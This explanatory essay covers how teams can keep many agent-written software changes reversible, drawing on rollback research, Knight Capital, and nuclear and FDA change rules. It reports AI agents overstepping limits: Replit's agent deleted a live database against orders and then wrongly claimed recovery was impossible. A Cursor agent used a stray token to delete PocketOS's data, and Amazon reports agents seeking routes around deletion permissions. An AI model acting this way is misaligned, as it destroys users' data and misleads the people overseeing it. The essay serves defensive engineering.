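Agents can write a repair in minutes, which makes it more tempting to fix forward instead of undoing the faulty change. But the repair is a new change that can also fail, and it often depends on the faulty one, which then becomes harder to remove.

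### Later changes get in the way

A revert deletes the lines that the original change added and puts back the lines that it deleted. If nothing has changed since, this restores the old code exactly. Otherwise, as *Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018) explains, Git has to merge the revert with the later changes, and the two may conflict.

Suppose each later change has a 1% chance of depending on the faulty one. Then the chance that none of *k* later changes depends on it is 0.99^*k*.

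| Changes made since | Chance of a clean revert |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

A team takes two months to make 300 changes at five a day, but only three days at 100 a day. Faults can stay hidden for longer than three days. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of the Linux kernel, found that when developers reverted a change, the median delay was 20, 60 or 250 days, depending on the type of change.

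The 5% figure is probably too low for an average change, because later changes depend on some changes more than others. If half of all changes never have anything depend on them, and each later change has a 2% chance of depending on any one of the other half, the average chance of dependence is still 1%. But after 300 changes, the team could cleanly revert about 50% of the changes rather than 5%. The ones it couldn't revert would be those with the most other code relying on them.

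In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) tried to remove individual merged pull requests from recent versions of open-source projects. They were creating realistic tasks for coding agents, not studying incidents. Among the changes that became usable tasks, Git could cleanly remove 25 of 119 in one project, 56 of 100 in another and 65 of 131 in a third. In a fourth project, a package rename had altered all 213 production files within three months, and Git could cleanly remove almost none of the changes made before it. Renames are usually harmless, and agents can do one in minutes.

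When Git failed to undo a change, the researchers often had a language model reconstruct the earlier code. They later checked 280 tasks and rejected 56 for defects this step had introduced. In 36 cases the model had removed an import (a line that makes code from elsewhere available) that the remaining code still needed. In 26 it had removed the only call to a function but left the function, and six cases had both defects. The researchers' automated validation had already passed 36 of the 56 rejected tasks. An agent can therefore help with a difficult revert, but its work needs as much checking as any other change.

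### Old code meets new data

A rollback replaces the program but usually not the data. Suppose the shop's new version stores shipping costs in cents, so it records a $5 charge as 500. After a rollback, the old version reads that record as $500. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, changes like this to how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason Amazon's teams can't roll back.

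Even a change to one number can cause this problem. AWS gives the example of two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers on the old version drop their connections to servers on the new one. This happens during both the rollout and a rollback, because both versions are running at the same time.

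Changes that delete data are hard to undo. freeCodeCamp's *How to manage blue-green deployments on AWS ECS with database migrations* warns that a team can't easily undo the removal of a database column. Switching off a feature flag doesn't help if the old code that then runs needs that column.

Restoring a backup can recover deleted data, but it may also erase whatever people have done since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this by having a program edit a text file, sometimes letting a second writer edit it afterwards, and then trying to undo the first edit. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it destroyed the second writer's work. Merging the saved copy with the current file kept that work if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they overlapped, someone had to resolve the conflict. In a similar test on a database, removing a table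 that an agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

### Effects outside the system

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the change must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. Emails and payments fail the last condition, and so does a wrong price that a customer has seen, even if the shop restores the correct one from a backup.

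They also labelled 536 tools that agents can use by how far their actions can be undone. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 went into the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only half of the new ratings matched the drafts, and nearly all the rest put the tool in a less reversible class.

The usual substitute for undoing such effects is compensation, a further action that makes up for the first, such as a refund. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. The pattern splits a long job into steps, pairs each with a compensating step, and runs the compensating steps in reverse order if the job fails. Some agent systems now work this way. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, that keeps a list of its actions so that a separate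 agent can reverse them.

Compensation gets harder when many agents work at once. Suppose one of the shop's agents wrongly halves the price of 400 orders, and a second agent uses the new totals to calculate refunds. Correcting the prices still leaves the refunds wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, and proposes requiring advance, explicit permission for actions without any compensation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

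### When the tools for undoing fail too

Rollback tools are software, so an outage can disable them too. If the shop's flags are in the same database as its orders, a database failure also disables the flags. In the Azure outage, the system had already saved the faulty settings as its "last known good" copy, so an automatic rollback would have restored the fault. The tools can also fail just because a defect is old. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, notes that rollback, staged release and flags were all useless against Microsoft's months-old defect.

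Safety rules can also block rollbacks. According to Graphite, which makes code-review tools, Amazon's pipelines can block deployments during an incident, and flag and configuration changes go through pipelines too. This stops new changes from confusing the engineers, but a team that copies the rule has to exempt rollbacks.

### Twenty flags, a million combinations

Each flag doubles the number of states a system can be in, so 20 flags allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years.

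Large projects have far more than 20 flags. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) counted 155 active flags in Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and 403 in GitLab, a software development platform. Developers are supposed to delete a flag once its feature is stable, but both projects added flags faster than they removed them. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab.

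Most combinations of settings are harmless, as are most pairs of changes. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) cites a study of eight small and medium-sized systems in which settings interacted much less than the number of combinations would suggest. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of settings among 20 flags.

The more serious problem is that a flag's "off" position gets out of date. Suppose a flag has been on for six months while the team made 2,000 other changes. Those changes ran on the live system only with the flag on, so switching it off puts the shop into a state that no customer has ever used, rather than the state of six months ago. A team that counts on a flag in an emergency should therefore keep testing the system with it off.

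### Knight Capital's rollback

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million after a faulty deployment, and its attempt to undo the deployment made matters worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to changes over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the program that sent its orders to the stock market, but left the code on its servers.
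2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a new trading programme to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.

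The staged rollout gave little protection, because the trading programme didn't begin until 1 August. That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too, spreading the fault from one server to eight. The rollback would have been sensible if the code had been the only change.

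Disconnecting the malfunctioning system from the market would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. Before trading opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the disaster.

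Knight's loss is a clear example of harm from accumulated changes. Leaving old code in place, moving a counter and reusing a flag did no harm while nothing could start Power Peg, and the missed server mattered only because all three had happened.

### Two databases that agents deleted

In each of the two best-known deletions by AI agents, a single action destroyed live data, so a limit on the number of changes would not have prevented it. These cases are still useful here because the people involved were badly misinformed about what they could undo.

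In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted the live database, which contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database.

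The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked, according to his 19 July post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025), though, reports that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer was a guess, and Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it.

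The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

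The volume held the live database, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it. The newest copy he could find was three months old. After he restored it, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Some of PocketOS's newer clients no longer existed in its database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the data after Crane wrote about the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, notes that Crane confirmed the recovery. The data apparently came from off-site copies that Railway keeps in case of disasters such as a fire. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

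Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletion commands sent by programs as well.

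Both customers got their data back after being told, or having good reason to think, that it was gone. But a team cannot plan on a recovery that depends on luck or a host's goodwill.

### Keeping changes reversible

A team can avoid most data problems by adding the new format before removing the old one. AWS does this in two deployments. To switch the shop from dollars to cents, the first would let every machine read a new field for cents while still writing only the old one. The second would start writing to the new field. The shop can roll back either step alone, but not both, because the original version can't read the new field, so AWS usually waits a few days between deployments. It also confirms that the first step has reached every server, which Knight did not do.

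The old field has to stay until the team has converted every old record. Deleting it is the only step that destroys anything, so a team could let agents do the other steps and require a person's approval for the deletion.

Rehearsing a rollback shows whether it works. AWS installs a new version on half of a test system, then on all of it, and then returns to the old version in the same two steps, with realistic traffic throughout. Some of its earlier tests missed faults because they used a single server or updated every server at once, so the two versions never ran side by side. Teams also need to rehearse restoring backups, and to keep those rehearsals separate from the live system. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk was still using test data from a weekend recovery exercise when the market opened on Monday.

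Backups need to be stored where an agent's credentials can't reach them. This protects them even when the agent ignores its instructions, as Replit's did. Replit now gives the agent a separate development database, according to its *Development and production*. A delay on deletions also helps if someone notices in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon, when the PocketOS deletion happened, ends on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone notices.

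The last safeguard is a limit on the number of unproven changes, meaning those that haven't yet run long enough to trust. A waiting period set in days doesn't limit that number, because in three days a team that makes five changes a day adds 15 more, while a team that makes 100 a day adds 300. Suppose that within one component of the shop, each later change has a 1% chance of depending on any given earlier one. If the team allows at most 30 unproven changes in that component, the chance of cleanly reverting even the oldest stays at about 74%. If the component receives 10 changes a day, the team can watch each one for three days. At 100 a day, the team has about seven hours to find a fault, unless it makes fewer changes.

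## How do nuclear and medical regulators limit accumulated changes?

A limit on unproven changes covers only the last few days or weeks of work. Reactors and medical devices can stay in use for decades while their owners keep modifying them, so regulators have had to decide how far a plant or device may change before somebody reviews it again as a whole.

How large a change looks depends on what the owner compares it with. Alaska Airlines' later greasing intervals would have looked much longer compared with the original 700 hours than with the interval just before.

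### What a reactor may change without permission

US nuclear plants may make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. The current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online collection of regulations. A plant needs approval first if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence, or if it would do any of the following:

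- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of calculation that the plant used to show it was safe

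For every change it makes on its own authority, the plant must record why none of these conditions applies. It must also send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

The plant compares each change with its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the case for its safety. Under the rule, that report counts as including the changes the plant has made since the last update, so the baseline moves with every change. This helps catch interactions between changes, because an engineer evaluating a new pump has to consider the plant as it is now. But the rule doesn't limit the total increase in risk, and it gives no number for a "minimal" increase. If a plant took "minimal" to mean 5%, twenty successive changes could each raise the frequency of an accident by 5% and together multiply it by 1.05^20, or about 2.7. An inspector might notice this in the plant's reports,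 but the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the increases.

### Limits on added risk

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives numerical guidelines for changes that need the agency's approval. A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that lists the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimates how often each would occur and adds up those frequencies. The guide is voluntary and does not cover changes that plants make on their own authority.

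| Increase in core damage events per million years of operation | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Considers it, usually without a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the plant's total is under 100 |
| Over 10 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A request should satisfy both sets, although the NRC treats the limits as approximate.

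Suppose a plant's model estimates 90 core damage events per million years, and over several years the plant proposes 12 changes that each add 0.9. Each change is in the lowest band, but together they add 10.8 and bring the plant's total to 100.8. If the plant had put all 12 into one request, the NRC would have compared the combined increase with the same limits and would not normally have considered the request.

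The guide calls for tracking the total risk from a plant's changes. The plant's model should include the effects of past changes, and the plant should list the added risk from any submitted change that isn't yet in the model. If a request comes close to a limit, the plant should also report the combined effect of its earlier changes and the trend. The total includes changes that reduce risk. However, the NRC sets no limit on how much risk a plant may add over a series of separate requests, so the safeguard depends on NRC staff noticing the trend and acting on it.

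Keeping the model up to date matters because the combined effect of several changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the core overheats only if two backup pumps both fail, the plant needs them once every 100 years, and each fails 1% of the time. That gives one core damage event per million years. Testing the first pump less often raises its failure rate to 1.9%, which adds 0.9 events per million years. The same change to the second pump would also add 0.9 on its own. Together, the two changes raise the total to 3.6, an increase of 2.6. If the model already includes the first change, the second adds 1.7, which puts the second change above the lowest band.

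Both pumps might also fail for the same reason, such as a mistake in the new test procedure. If this happened on 0.1% of the occasions when the plant needed them, it would add ten events per million years, far more than the two changes appeared to add. The NRC's main concern when a plant makes such changes is that changes to a large class of equipment could together cause more failures than expected, including common-cause failures. It therefore expects plants to introduce a change more slowly and in phases when it affects equipment across the plant and its effects are uncertain.

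A nuclear plant's operator can bundle changes so that reductions in risk offset increases, but it should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. If the operator later alters one part of an approved bundle, it has to consider whether the rest is still acceptable.

The NRC doesn't rely on the calculated total alone, because the model leaves out some factors that affect risk. For example, nobody can yet calculate the effect of a plant's management quality. A change must therefore also preserve adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, even if its calculated added risk is close to zero.

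### A proposal to put numbers on the smaller changes

The NRC may soon let plants use these risk figures for changes they approve themselves. It proposed this in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) dates to 1 July. Under the proposal, a plant could use its risk model to show that any increase in accidents or malfunctions is minimal. The NRC would have to have already accepted the model for another purpose, and the change would still have to preserve margins and layers of protection. A plant could also change its calculation methods without approval if it used an NRC-approved programme to check them.

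The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, called a different rule the first major reactor change the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order. Marlin (2026), in the forum post *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, gives December as the expected date for a final version.

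The proposal could reduce or increase cumulative risk. Plants would probably make more changes without outside review, but they would put numbers on some changes that they now judge in words, and numbers are easier to add up. In explaining this part of the proposal, the NRC does not say that plants must add them up.

### Comparing a device with the last cleared version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a baseline that stays fixed for longer. Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission arguing that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. After the FDA clears the device, the manufacturer can make minor changes without a new submission, but changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness require one.

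FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives guidance on when a software change requires a new submission. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) explained when the guidance was still a draft, the manufacturer compares the device at each change with the version that the FDA most recently cleared, and considers the combined effect of every change since. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) likewise advises that manufacturers must make a new submission if the combined effect crosses the threshold, even if no single change does.

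Suppose the FDA has cleared a heart monitor that sounds an alarm within ten seconds of a dangerous rhythm. To reduce false alarms, the manufacturer releases updates that each add one second to the delay. Each update is minor compared with the previous version. But if the manufacturer has concluded that adding more than three seconds could harm patients, comparing each update with the cleared version stops the fourth one.

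Once the FDA clears the slower monitor, that version becomes the new baseline, so the device can still drift over many years, but only through a series of full reviews. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, the baseline moves with each change the plant approves itself.

Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Is a Software Change Really a Change That Requires FDA Review* (2016) notes that, under the draft, a submission for one change should also describe the manufacturer's other changes since the last clearance, including those that didn't need a submission, so the FDA can review the device as it now is. If a manufacturer makes several changes at once and only one needs clearance, it can release the others immediately, provided they don't depend on that one.

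Under one common exemption, updates that only strengthen security generally don't need a new submission, as long as they have no other effect on the device. That condition is hard to judge by looking at a change alone. Cloudflare's engineers could reasonably have believed that the permissions change that took down its network would only strengthen security.

Manufacturers have also resisted triggers they considered too sensitive. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the FDA tried to update its guidance in 2011, and industry objected that the change would greatly increase the number of submissions. Congress forced the agency to withdraw the draft the next year.

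### Approving a range of changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains an AI model every month can't easily make a submission each time. The FDA therefore allows predetermined change control plans, which it covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what their effects will be (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

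How well such a plan prevents drift depends on its tests. Suppose a program detects 95% of strokes in a fixed set of brain scans. If the plan requires every retrained version to detect at least 93%, the program can never fall below that on those scans. If the plan only requires each version to be within one percentage point of the last, ten retrainings could lower the detection rate to 85%.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider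 specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

The baseline here is the original assessment, but the definition has no rule for changes that affect compliance only in combination. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Most production software, including that of an ordinary online shop, is not high-risk under the Act.

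### What works for software

Regulators in both fields use a baseline, some account of the total change since that baseline, and a trigger for a full review. Their rules come with no measurements of how many accidents they have prevented, so the case for copying them rests mainly on their logic. The rules are also designed for far fewer changes than a software company makes. Meta's RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 in a day. If a nuclear-style evaluation took half an hour to write, evaluating each of those changes would take more than 1,500 people working eight-hour days. AI could write the evaluations, but people would have time to read very few of them.

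Software companies also rarely have a model of their total risk. A reactor's model stays useful because most of its pumps and valves don't change from year to year, but a model of a system that changes thousands of times a day would soon be wrong. Adding up risk scores only partly replaces such a model.

Total risk is often easier to measure in software than in nuclear power. A company with several incidents a month can count them, but nobody can check an estimate of one core damage event per million years by waiting for accidents. Error budgets, which limit how unreliable a service may be over a period, rely on this kind of measurement. Counting incidents is much less informative about the rare outages that do most of the damage.

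A running total can also work without a risk model if the changes use up something measurable. Suppose the shop's team lets a checkout hold a connection for at most 12 seconds. The longer timeout and the extra retries each stay within that limit alone but exceed it together, so a check against the limit blocks whichever comes second. The check must count the first change even if it hasn't taken effect yet, or two agents working at the same time could both pass. The team must also have thought to limit connection time.

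The fixed baseline is easiest to keep as a set of measurements. Keeping an old version running for comparison is expensive, but a team can record the system's response times, memory use and spare capacity at each full review. A rule requiring a review once memory use had grown by 20% would have caught the 36% rise that Tran and colleagues measured in AI-written C++, even if no single change added a noticeable amount. This works only if agents cannot reset the baseline themselves.

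Triggers need the most adjustment. If one change in 1,000 called for a full review, a company making 25,000 changes a day would need 25 full reviews a day. Triggering a review when a total crosses its limit would be more practical, with individual triggers reserved for a few kinds of change. The nuclear rule on methods of calculation suggests including an agent's edits to the tests, the canary's limits or the risk model, because these edits change how the company judges every later change. Software can recognise them by the files they touch. A change that makes a new type of failure possible is much harder to recognise automatically.

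Advance approval is the easiest practice to apply to production systems, and Meta's runbooks already resemble the FDA's plans. But an FDA plan covers one device from one manufacturer, while dozens of runbooks may alter the same component. The runbooks would need a limit on their combined effect as well as a limit for each one.

Outside regulation is the hardest part of this approach for software teams to copy. When accumulated changes to a reactor or a heart monitor reach the limit, its owner needs approval from a regulator, which can refuse. A software team that sets its own limits can raise them whenever those limits would delay a release.

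## How can a team oversee the total and not only each change?

No regulator adds up a software team's changes, so the team has to set its own limits and decide in advance what happens when it reaches them. It can limit the total harm, the number of changes, or how far one failure can spread. It can also look for accumulated problems by keeping records, running audits, and comparing the system with an older version.

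### A limit on total harm

An error budget is the amount of failure that a team will tolerate over a period. A promise of 99.9% availability leaves 0.1% of the time for failures, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A team can count failed requests instead of minutes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a model policy from Google for a game service that is allowed to fail 1,000 of every million requests. If it fails more than that over four weeks, the team halts every change except top-priority repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The team must also conduct a postmortem for any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

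The budget counts harm from any cause, including changes that fail only in combination. It also slows releases without anyone estimating the risk of a particular change. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's changes causes an incident, and each incident takes the shop down for six minutes. Each change then causes an average of 0.36 seconds of downtime, and 7,200 changes use up the 43.2-minute budget. If agents raise the volume to 20,000 changes a month, the budget runs out after about 11 days and releases stop.

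In practice the shop has to stay well below 7,200 changes a month. The budget covers at most seven six-minute incidents. If the shop averages seven a month, it will have eight or more in about 40% of months just by chance. To exceed the budget in only one month in 20, it has to average four incidents, which means about 4,000 changes a month.

Freezing releases should help, because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood's policy. But changes pile up if work continues during a freeze, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Agents that make 2,000 changes a day would have 14,000 waiting after a week. A freeze therefore also has to stop agents from starting new work.

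A team can also respond in steps. In one policy Google Cloud describes, automated alerts come first, and then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Once half the budget is gone, a team could halve the number of changes its agents are allowed to make.

Error budgets measure harm only after users have suffered it. Microsoft's July update, for example, would have used none of the budget for more than three months. Budgets also work poorly for rare disasters, since one six-hour outage uses up more than eight months of budget. In an article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Google engineers argue that privacy breaches and data loss need a budget of zero, which means preventing them rather than keeping them infrequent.

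### Dividing the budget among agents

If each agent has its own share of the budget, the team can stop a bad one without stopping the rest. But very small shares don't work. If ten agents get 4.3 minutes each, a single six-minute incident puts any of them over the limit, even one with a good record.

Dividing the budget by model version makes more sense than dividing it by agent, because agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Ten agents could each stay within a small allowance while the model they share causes most of the shop's downtime.

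The team also needs a rule for incidents with several causes. If one model wrote the longer timeout and another wrote the extra retries, the shop could count the whole outage against each model, but only once in the overall total. The team should leave some of the budget unassigned to any model, to cover network failures and changes made by people.

### Caps on the number of changes

A daily cap on each source of changes limits how many bad ones can accumulate before anyone notices. Meta's RADAR, for example, has a daily cap for each runbook. If an agent may make 200 changes a day and its mistakes take three days to detect, a bad model update leaves at most 600 changes to check.

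Capping the number of changes that go live in a component at the same time reduces interactions between them. Halving that number removes about three-quarters of the pairs that could interact.

Many agents can still make the same mistake in different components without exceeding either cap. AWS lists this as a risk of coding agents, which can spread a flawed pattern across many codebases before anyone identifies it. The shop could also limit how many times agents make the same kind of edit. For example, after agents add retries in three places, the shop might watch those for a few days before allowing more.

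Google builds such limits into its tools instead of relying on agents to respect them. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how this works in site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for the job of keeping live systems running. An agent that wants to move traffic away from a group of machines has to send its request to a separate program, which checks whether the remaining machines have enough capacity and enforces a global limit on such actions. The same rules apply to requests from people. Google also considers the state of the error budget, deployments in progress and the time of day, so an agent may need a person's approval at a busy time for something it could do alone at a quiet one.

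Capping the number of changes delays harmless work. Agents may also pack several edits into one change to stay under the cap, so it should count lines or settings too. No company seems to have published incident rates with and without caps, so the argument for them is based on arithmetic.

### Records of who changed what, and why

A useful record of the shop's timeout change would name the agent, its model version, its task, the documents it read, the checks the change passed and the person responsible for the agent. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Amazon's logs attribute such actions to an agent working on behalf of a named employee, not to the employee. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* adds that agents must not be able to edit these records, just as companies don't let employees edit their own audit logs.

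Records rarely prevent the first failure, but they help a team find others with the same cause. When someone discovers that the shop's wiki is wrong about duplicate payments, the team can search for changes whose authors read that page and find the unsafe retries, including those that haven't failed yet. The records also let the team calculate a failure rate for each model, which outsiders could not do in the Amazon disputes.

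Approvals need records too, because they go out of date. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that links each approval or test result to a hash, a short string calculated from the approved code and everything that code imports. If any of it changes, the hash changes and the approval expires. Suppose the shop keeps its timeout and its retry limit in the same part of the code. When the second agent changes the retry limit, the approval of the timeout expires, so a reviewer has to consider the two together.

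In tests on five open-source projects, this method required rechecking 7.9% to 81.9% of results after a change. If results had been linked to the whole codebase, every change would have expired all of them. Linking each result only to its own part of the code would have missed 23% to 68% of the results that needed rechecking. The method's higher recheck rates suggest that it could require a lot of work in tightly connected code. It also follows only links in the code, so it would not have connected Cloudflare's permissions change to the query that depended on the old permissions. The researchers did not test whether agents using the tool cause fewer failures.

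### Reviewing the net difference

At 2,000 changes a day, a team makes 180,000 in a quarter. Nobody can read them all, but many overwrite each other, so the difference between the system at the start of the quarter and at the end is smaller than all the changes combined. A timeout that agents have edited 30 times appears in that difference as one change, from two seconds to five.

Such a comparison also puts related changes side by side. If the retry limit's change from one to three appears a few lines further down, the reader can see that the two changes together let a checkout hold a connection five times as long.

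Even the net difference in the code will usually be too long to read, so people can focus on settings, permissions, the connections between components, and measurements such as memory use and spare capacity. The baseline should be old enough to reveal drift, as in the FDA's comparisons with the last cleared device.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends periodic reviews, for example every quarter, because drift otherwise accumulates unnoticed. Its advice concerns changes to the agents themselves, such as new prompts and tools, but the reasoning also applies to the systems they maintain. A busy team might do better to schedule reviews by volume. At 2,000 changes a day, a review after every 20,000 changes would come every ten days. AWS also warns that teams bypass a heavy process when a change is urgent,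 so it is better to keep reviews short enough that people don't avoid them, even if that makes them less thorough.

This method works well for detecting gradual drift and conflicting settings. It would probably not reveal a fault that depends on timing, such as the race between Amazon's DNS programs, because each setting could look correct.

### What random audits find

Suppose 2,000 changes go live in a day and 10 of them are harmful. If an auditor checks each change with a probability of 1%, the chance of checking at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking about 26% of changes, or 520 a day. In either case, the auditor still has to recognise the fault.

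Random audits are much better at finding mistakes that many changes share. If 200 of the 2,000 changes contain the same unsafe retry, a 1% audit has an 87% chance of including at least one of them that day.

The audits also give an estimate of how many harmful changes the other checks miss. Over 30 days, a 1% audit covers about 600 of the team's 60,000 changes. If three turn out to be harmful, the team's total is probably between 60 and 880. That range is wide, but a risk score can't provide such an estimate, because it is based only on harm that people have already noticed.

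The team should choose which changes to audit after the agents have finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the audited ones. To look for interactions, auditors can read each selected change alongside everything else that went live in the same component that week. Doing 20 of these audits a day, at half an hour each, takes ten hours, which is more than one person's job.

### Keeping failures small

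The shop could also divide its system into 20 separate copies, called cells, each serving 5% of customers with its own database and settings. If a bad change takes one cell down for 43.2 minutes, the shop uses about 2.2 minutes of its error budget, measured by requests, instead of all of it.

Isolation limits the large outages that can account for most of the damage. But it works only if changes reach the cells at different times and the cells don't depend on the same things. Cloudflare's oversized file went to every machine in its network. At Microsoft, a separate fault let a failure cross the boundaries between regional groups.

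Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that for reliability, a company has to pay for extra machines and its engineers have to spend time reducing risk instead of building features. With 20 cells, each cell needs its own spare capacity, and the team has to run 20 databases.

Agents also need limits on which tools they can use and which data they can reach. AWS recommends setting these limits outside the agent, because a model can't reliably enforce limits that appear only in its instructions. PocketOS's database would have stayed online if the token the agent found had let it manage web addresses but not delete anything.

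An agent may still look for a way around a limit. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, said in an interview that an agent without permission to delete a database often tries another route to the same goal. The Next Web reports that Amazon got much better results by also telling the agent that the deletion would disrupt the live system.

### Properties that every change must preserve

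A formal proof covers every input within its stated conditions, whereas a test tries only particular inputs. Someone first states a property mathematically, such as "the shop never charges twice for one order". A person or an agent then writes a proof that the code has it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

If the team accepts a change only when a proof of a property still works for the combined code, that property holds after 10,000 changes as surely as after one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many changes there were or who wrote them, so it protects against interactions between changes in a way that review and canaries can't.

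Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. Kleppmann had expected AI to make such proofs much cheaper in *Prediction* (2025). If a model invents a faulty step, it does little harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again.

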